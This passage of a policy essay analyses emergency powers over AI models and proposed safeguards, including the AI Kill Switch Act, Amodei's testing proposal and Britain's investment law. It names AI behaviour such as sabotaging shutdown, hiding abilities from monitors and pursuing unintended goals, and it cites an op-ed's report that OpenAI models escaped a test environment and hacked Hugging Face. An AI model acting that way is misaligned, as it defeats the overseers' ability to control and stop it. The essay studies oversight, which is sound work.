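Within a month, a government can go from treating a chip as merchandise to treating it as a danger to the nation. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, offers a theory of such changes. In this theory, someone in authority declares that something people value, such as the state, faces a threat to its survival and that only emergency measures will help. If the audience accepts this, the speaker can break rules that would normally apply to them. The book calls this process "securitisation" because it takes the issue out of ordinary politics,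 with its debates and compromises, and makes it a matter of security.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic closely fits the theory. When it was still a contract disagreement, Hegseth could have ended it by buying from another company. Calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk let him use much stronger powers. The theory also explains why the audience matters, since Judge Lin did not accept the claim but the D.C. Circuit majority did.

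Some threats are real, however. Buzan and his colleagues studied how people make security claims and deliberately left aside whether the claims are true. An official who receives a report of a flaw in a powerful hacking model has to judge whether the report is true. The political theorist Rita Floyd has argued that securitisation can be morally right if the threat is real and the response proportionate. That test is more useful for AI policy. A short pause to examine Fable could have passed it, but Hegseth's attempted boycott could not.

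Governments can also cite national security as a reason to remove rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race and can repair the damage later. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate rejected the ban by 99 votes to 1.

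Abiri replies that a lead gained in this way would not last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Test scores may understate the American advantage, since a country with more chips can run many more copies of an equally good model. But the figures make it harder to argue that a few months without safety rules would secure a permanent lead. He also thinks the belief persists because it suits companies and politicians. That is an inference about their motives, and some may simply be afraid of China.

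### When nobody else has to agree

Broad security laws make it easy for officials to change policy in either direction. The Commerce Department stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule four months after publishing it, suspended the Affiliates Rule within two months and withdrew the Fable order in less than three weeks. It did not need a judge or Congress to agree to any of these changes.

The Google search case was much more stable than the case against Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper. It continued through two changes of president, and dropping it would have achieved little because a group of states was also suing. In the Hewlett Packard Enterprise case, the Justice Department had sued alone and could settle as soon as its leaders wanted to. Both were antitrust cases, so the number of parties who had to agree to end a case seems to have mattered more than its subject.

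These few disputes became famous because they went badly, so they cannot show how often officials reverse themselves in general. Easy reversal let the government correct the Fable order quickly, while a slow procedure might have kept a mistaken ban in place for a year. But it also strengthens every other influence on officials, because a lobbyist, a trade negotiator or an angry minister has to persuade only a few people.

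### China's cycles

The legal scholar Angela Zhang has a theory of why Chinese technology policy swings so far. Her main example is the crackdown that began in late 2020, when officials stopped the financial technology company Ant Group from listing its shares two days before trading was due to start. On Christmas Eve the antitrust regulator announced in one sentence that it was investigating Alibaba, Ant's sister company, and Alibaba's shares fell by more than 13 per cent the next trading day. When the regulator fined Alibaba $2.8 billion four months later, the shares rose because investors had feared worse. The campaign lasted about 18 months and ended after scaring away investors.

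Zhang explained the mechanism in an interview with Hendrix (2024), *How China Regulates Tech*. Chinese regulators answer to the leaders above them. While the leaders want growth or send unclear signals, regulators do very little, and problems build up. Once the leaders demand action, regulators do too much to show their loyalty. Bad news travels slowly up the hierarchy, so the leaders learn of the damage late and then reverse course abruptly. She thinks the officials in the Ant case had genuine worries about financial stability but handled them badly.

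Zhang expected AI to follow the same course. China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, required public services that could shape opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) argues that these apparently strict rules gave the public little protection and mainly signalled that the government wanted the industry to grow. The state had invested in AI companies, supplied them with data and bought their products, so it had little wish to hold them back. A weak economy and American chip controls gave it further reason to be lenient. She warned in The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI* that this laxity "could sow the seeds for a regulatory crisis tomorrow".

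By December 2026 the first part of this forecast looks right, but the crackdown has not come. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement intensified during 2026, mostly over the labelling of AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. The abruptness of the Manus ban reminded Ren of the Ant affair, but the ban concerned who could own Chinese technology, and officials did not follow it with a general attack on AI companies. Manus soon raised more money. Alibaba, which had lost more than three quarters of its market value during the earlier crackdown, increased its investment spending by 60 per cent in the quarter to September.

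A crackdown could still come, which makes the theory hard to refute. It would be easier to test if it predicted how long the lax phase would last or how serious a problem must become before the leaders act.

Carnegie Endowment (2024) explains China's AI rules better than Zhang's theory does. It traces them to a gradual process in which mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers argued over drafts. That process should produce a series of narrow rules, and China did regulate recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI one after another. Zhang's theory better explains sudden decisions from the top, such as the ban on the Manus sale.

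Zhang doubts that Western governments could behave the same way, because their regulators face strict court review when they pursue large companies. That is largely true of American antitrust law but much less true of American export controls, which largely escape such review. The government gave Nvidia little warning before it stopped H20 sales in April 2025, about as little as Ant's investors had received.

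## Legal designs that allow action and limit discretion

A law can let officials act at once but require them to justify the action within days, as American surveillance law does. Federal agents normally need an order from a special court before they tap a suspected spy's phone. In an emergency, the attorney general can approve the tap immediately but must apply to the court within seven days. If the judge refuses, the tap must stop. Critics complain that this court approves almost everything, so a deadline does not guarantee a sceptical judge, but an official must still write down the facts and sign them.

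Several people proposed something similar for AI in 2026.

### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *Policy on the AI Exponential* on 10 June 2026, two days before the Commerce Department restricted his company's newest models. The paper compares advanced AI models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify. Its proposal would require outside experts to test every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed an unacceptable risk. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government licenses and inspects.

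Officials could use this power only against the four dangers, and the law would need "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The first limit is useful because refusing a contract term, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon, does not create any of the four dangers. The second is incomplete because Amodei does not say what the protective measures would be. The word "unacceptable" is also vague enough that an official could set the acceptable level of risk just below the score of a company he dislikes.

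Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* then argued that Amodei's fears conveniently hurt his competitors. David Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026) replied that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

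The accusation of self-interest is somewhat plausible for compulsory tests, which a rich lab can afford more easily than a start-up. It is less plausible for the blocking power, since Anthropic was the first company to have its models blocked. Rozenshtein doubts that Amodei had in mind a letter that set no standards, and wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

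In July 2026, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a more detailed bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). It covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to be able to cut off users' access and shut the systems down.

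The secretary of homeland security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), could order a company to use that ability after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. There are four kinds of incident:

- Something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
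- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the damage reaches $100 million.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss of control.

The second definition is clear enough for a court to apply. The last is much looser, because an AI agent that reorganises the wrong database might also count as pursuing an unintended goal. But the bill requires the government's response to be proportionate, so a court would probably not accept a shutdown in that case.

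The trigger is also too narrow, because it requires that an incident has already occurred. Officials who learn that a model will probably help cause a disaster within days cannot yet use the emergency power. They also could not have used it against Fable 5, because Amazon's researchers had reported a flaw, not an incident.

A company could ask the agency within 48 hours to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. The agency would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for the court and no expiry date for the order. It requires a report to Congress, but does not provide compensation or require officials to treat comparable systems alike.

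After a hearing, a company could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company with annual revenue of $36.5 billion takes in $100 million a day, so paying the larger fine might cost it less than obeying. The attorney general could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably deter such a company more.

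Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, a supporter of the kill switch quoted by Ted Lieu's office, argues that cars can go fast because they have brakes, and that customers will trust AI agents more if someone can stop them. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece republished by Lieu's office, cites OpenAI models that got out of a test environment, operated on the internet for four days and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

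The bill may not cover that incident, because it exempts whatever happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that this excludes the events that alarmed Congress. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a model hacking another company is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so a company could argue that the incident falls under that term.

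CyberScoop's main objection is that a compulsory switch gives attackers a target. In 1993 the National Security Agency developed the Clipper Chip, an encryption device with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The comparison is not very close, because the AI company would keep control of its switch. Leading labs can already turn off the models on their servers, and Anthropic did so within about five hours in June. CyberScoop is more persuasive when it warns that the switch would put off foreign governments, some of which had already complained about the Fable shutdown.

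### The bill that stopped in the Senate

On 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to make model review compulsory by passing the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Warner, a Democrat, asked for unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected.

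Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that, under the bill, a new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of the most advanced models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

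Cruz said that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws. His first objection is a good one after the events of June, because the department that sent the Fable letter would also house the board. It is an argument for moving the board or adding judges. Cruz was negotiating his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that those talks had also stalled.

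Republicans also disagree among themselves. Bolt (2026) reports in *Rand Paul Blocks John Kennedy's AI 'Kill Switch' Bill* that earlier in September, Rand Paul blocked fellow Republican John Kennedy's attempt to pass an AI Emergency Button Act.

### What officials should have to show

The first safeguard is a defined trigger. A threshold in dollars or computing power is easy to check, but a company can stay just below it, and a cheap model may be more dangerous than an expensive one. An earlier Warner bill, which the U.S. Senate (2026) received in July, covers any model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. This criterion tracks the danger more closely but leaves more to officials' judgement. A published test score would be a reasonable compromise, but *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports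 that the White House framework was still secret in October.

An equal-treatment rule would require officials who restrict one model to restrict every other model with the same dangerous ability, or explain why not. This would discourage officials from acting on a grudge, because an order against a company they dislike would also affect several they like. Testing the other models takes time, so the law could allow the first order immediately and give officials ten days for the comparison. Officials could try to evade the rule by describing the danger so narrowly that only one model fits. Equal treatment would also be incomplete, because no American order can stop people from using a Chinese model they have already downloaded.

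Writing down reasons takes little time, since an official who knows enough to shut down a product can usually explain why in two pages. Officials should write their reasons before issuing the order, because the Pentagon's explanation for excluding Anthropic changed several times once the case reached court. Publishing the reasons could tell hackers about a flaw before anyone repairs it, so the company might see them in full immediately and the public only later. Officials could still evade the requirement with boilerplate such as "The model presents a risk to national security," which is too general to be useful.

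The technical findings should come from people who do not work for the deciding official. The government's main AI testers belong to the Commerce Department, so they answer to the secretary who signed the Fable order. Aviation is a better model because Congress separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, from the department that regulates airlines, so that investigators could criticise the regulator. But a president can still put pressure on such a board, and Trump dismissed a member of the safety board in 2025.

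Private organizations could also do the testing. A bipartisan House bill would have government-licensed "independent verification organizations" audit the labs, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A coalition letter published by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) also asks for compulsory, independent audits. But private testers may want more work from the companies they test, and few people can do the job. With either kind of tester, a full evaluation may take weeks, so in an emergency officials would have to act on a preliminary finding.

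### What should happen after the order

Emergency orders should expire unless somebody renews them. A temporary restraining order that a US federal judge issues without hearing the other side normally lasts at most 14 days, and the judge can extend it only once, for the same period, unless the other side agrees to more. Under that rule, the Fable order would have expired on 26 June, four days before its withdrawal, unless officials had justified an extension.

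If an order expires after a fortnight, the company might wait it out without fixing the flaw, or officials might issue the same order again. The law could address the first problem by letting a judge extend the order if the danger remains, and the second by requiring new evidence for another order.

Court review is of little use unless it is quick. One judge blocked part of the government's action against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, but the appeals court took 200 days to reach a final judgment on the rest. A statute could require a first ruling within two weeks.

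Secret evidence need not prevent a company from challenging a government decision. Lawyers with security clearances have represented prisoners at Guantánamo Bay and read classified evidence against them. But such a lawyer cannot discuss the secrets with the client, and may miss a technical mistake that an engineer would quickly spot. AI companies have an advantage over most prisoners because some of their engineers already hold clearances.

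Requiring the government to compensate companies for unjustified orders would make officials consider the cost of being wrong. In ordinary lawsuits, someone who asks a judge for an emergency order usually has to put up money in case the order turns out to be unjustified, but the federal government is exempt. Congress could require compensation only when a court finds that the government lacked a reasonable basis for acting, because paying for every shutdown would reward companies that release dangerous products and might deter officials from stopping one. An official who acts on a grudge loses nothing personally when taxpayers pay, so the money should at least come from the department's own budget.

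Reports to the legislature are the easiest safeguard to adopt, but they are probably also the easiest to ignore. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious incidents, while the AI Kill Switch Act sets no deadline for the report it requires. Legislators may leak secrets, and members of the president's party may not want to read bad news. The Pentagon's letters to Congress about Anthropic lacked the explanation that the law required, and nothing happened until a judge noticed. Congress could prevent this by making an order lapse if the report is late or incomplete.

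All eight safeguards fail if officials can use another power that lacks them. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export law in place, so a commerce secretary who could not meet the Act's conditions could send another letter under export law. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic similarly survived under a second statute. A careful law would have to be the only legal basis for ordering a domestic AI model offline. Security agencies would resist giving up the older powers, and their objection would be reasonable if the new law left gaps.

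### Britain's investment law

Britain has used several of these safeguards since the National Security and Investment Act 2021 came fully into force in January 2022. The Act covers purchases of companies and assets, not releases of models. Anyone who wants more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive sectors must first get the government's approval, or the purchase is legally void. The original rules listed 17 such sectors, including AI. British buyers have to apply as well as foreign ones, which is a kind of equal treatment but creates a lot of paperwork for harmless deals.

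The original AI rule covered companies that develop AI for identifying or tracking people, objects or events, for advanced robotics, or for cyber security. Ministers wrote it before ChatGPT was released. A general-purpose agent like Manus might not have fitted any of the three purposes, so its buyer might not have had to notify anyone. But ministers can call in a deal for review even outside the sectors where notification is compulsory, generally within six months of learning about it and five years of its completion. They can update the sector definitions by regulation, with Parliament's approval, and consulted on changes in 2025.

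The British government has 30 working days to clear a purchase or call it in for a full assessment. The assessment takes up to 30 more, and ministers can add another 45. The total of 105 working days is the same as in China, but in Britain any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. Time the government spends waiting for information it has demanded does not count towards these limits.

To block a purchase, the minister must conclude that it probably creates a risk to national security and reasonably consider the order necessary and proportionate. The buyer gets the reasons, with sensitive parts left out, and normally has 28 days to challenge the order in court. The minister must also report to Parliament every year. In the year to March 2025, the government received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals for review and made 17 final orders, equal to about 1.5 per cent of notifications.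 Most of those orders let the deal proceed with conditions. Most buyers therefore face little more than a delay.

Court review has been a weaker check on ministers. In December 2022 they ordered LetterOne, an investment company with sanctioned Russians among its owners, to sell Upp, a small broadband company. The High Court upheld the order almost two years later, after LetterOne had sold Upp, and gave considerable weight to the ministers' judgement. The Act does not entitle a company forced to sell to compensation, though ministers may give financial assistance to a company affected by an order.

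The Act also does not define "national security" or require an independent technical finding, so a minister could still misuse it to act on a personal grudge. However, he would have to issue the order in writing and by a deadline, and it would appear in the next annual report alongside a thousand ordinary cases.

### Would the safeguards have changed anything?

The table estimates what each safeguard would probably have changed if it alone had been added to the law and enforced. "Decision" means officials might not have acted at all, "length" means the measure would have ended sooner, and "reach" means it would have covered less.

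| Safeguard | Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic | Fable order | H20 chip letter and 15 per cent payment | Manus ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined trigger | Decision, if the law required hostile conduct | Reach: Mythos 5 left out | Little | Reach: only the Chinese subsidiaries |
| Equal treatment | Decision | Decision, if other models matched Fable | Little | Little |
| Written reasons | Little | Length: an earlier repair | Decision on the payment, perhaps | Little |
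| Independent findings | Decision | Decision or length | Little | Reach: only technology from China |
| Orders that lapse | Length | Length, by a few days | Little | Little |
| Prompt court review | Length and reach | Reach: remote users | Decision on the payment, if a company sued | Little |
| Compensation | Reach | Length | Reach: existing orders spared | Little |
| Reports to the legislature | Little | Little | Little | Little |

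Independent findings and equal treatment would have mattered most in the two disputes about Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than other opaque models, so an outside tester would have had little to report to the Pentagon. The outcome in the Fable case is less certain, because an independent body might have found the model more dangerous than its competitors, which would have given officials a much better case for their order.

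Neither safeguard would have made much difference in the chip case, because the H20's speed was well known and the government gave AMD similar terms. The payment was the weak part of the arrangement, and officials might have hesitated to defend it in writing. If the government had owed Nvidia compensation for cancelled orders, it would probably have let the company fill them first.

The entries for Manus assume that a Chinese court would overrule the country's planning agency on a matter of security, which there is little reason to expect. Even a well-enforced law that makes a government state its policy openly cannot make the government abandon that policy.

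### Objections to writing it down

Some people think AI changes too fast for statutes. Amodei held back from supporting strict rules in 2023 and 2024 because he thought they might add pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. Britain's definition of AI shows how quickly a list can become outdated. Lawmakers can let an agency update the technical parts. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, would require new definitions every year. But each update gives officials another chance to favour someone, and CyberScoop already argues that the bill gives CISA too much discretion over what counts as a risk.

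Procedural rules, such as a duty to give reasons or a 14-day limit, should go out of date more slowly than test scores because they do not depend on how a model works. If Congress fixed the procedure and left the test scores to an expert board, it would not have to pass a new law every time the models improved. Congress could also make the whole law expire after five years. That would force a debate, but it would risk a gap in protection if Congress failed to renew the law.

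Others object that officials will abuse any power to block a model. Recent history supports this, and an official may feel freer to use a power that Congress has clearly granted than one he has to find in the details of export law. But officials can act without a new law, as they did when they switched off two models in June 2026. The objection is convincing against a bill that adds a new power and keeps the old ones, as the current bills appear to do, but much less convincing against one that replaces the old powers.

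The third objection is that judges cannot assess the risk of a cyberattack or a rogue model. This is generally true, and wrongly lifting an order could cause serious harm. But judges would rarely have to assess that risk themselves. They can check whether an independent tester examined the model, whether the findings support the order, and whether officials considered a milder measure. Noticing that a report is missing, or that its author was negotiating with the company at the time, requires no knowledge of neural networks.

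Judges also disagree, as the two Anthropic rulings show, and a clearer statute would leave them less to disagree about. If Congress wants to protect suppliers that openly insist on a contract term, it can do so with one sentence in the procurement law, and courts would then not have to rely on a dictionary definition of "manipulate".
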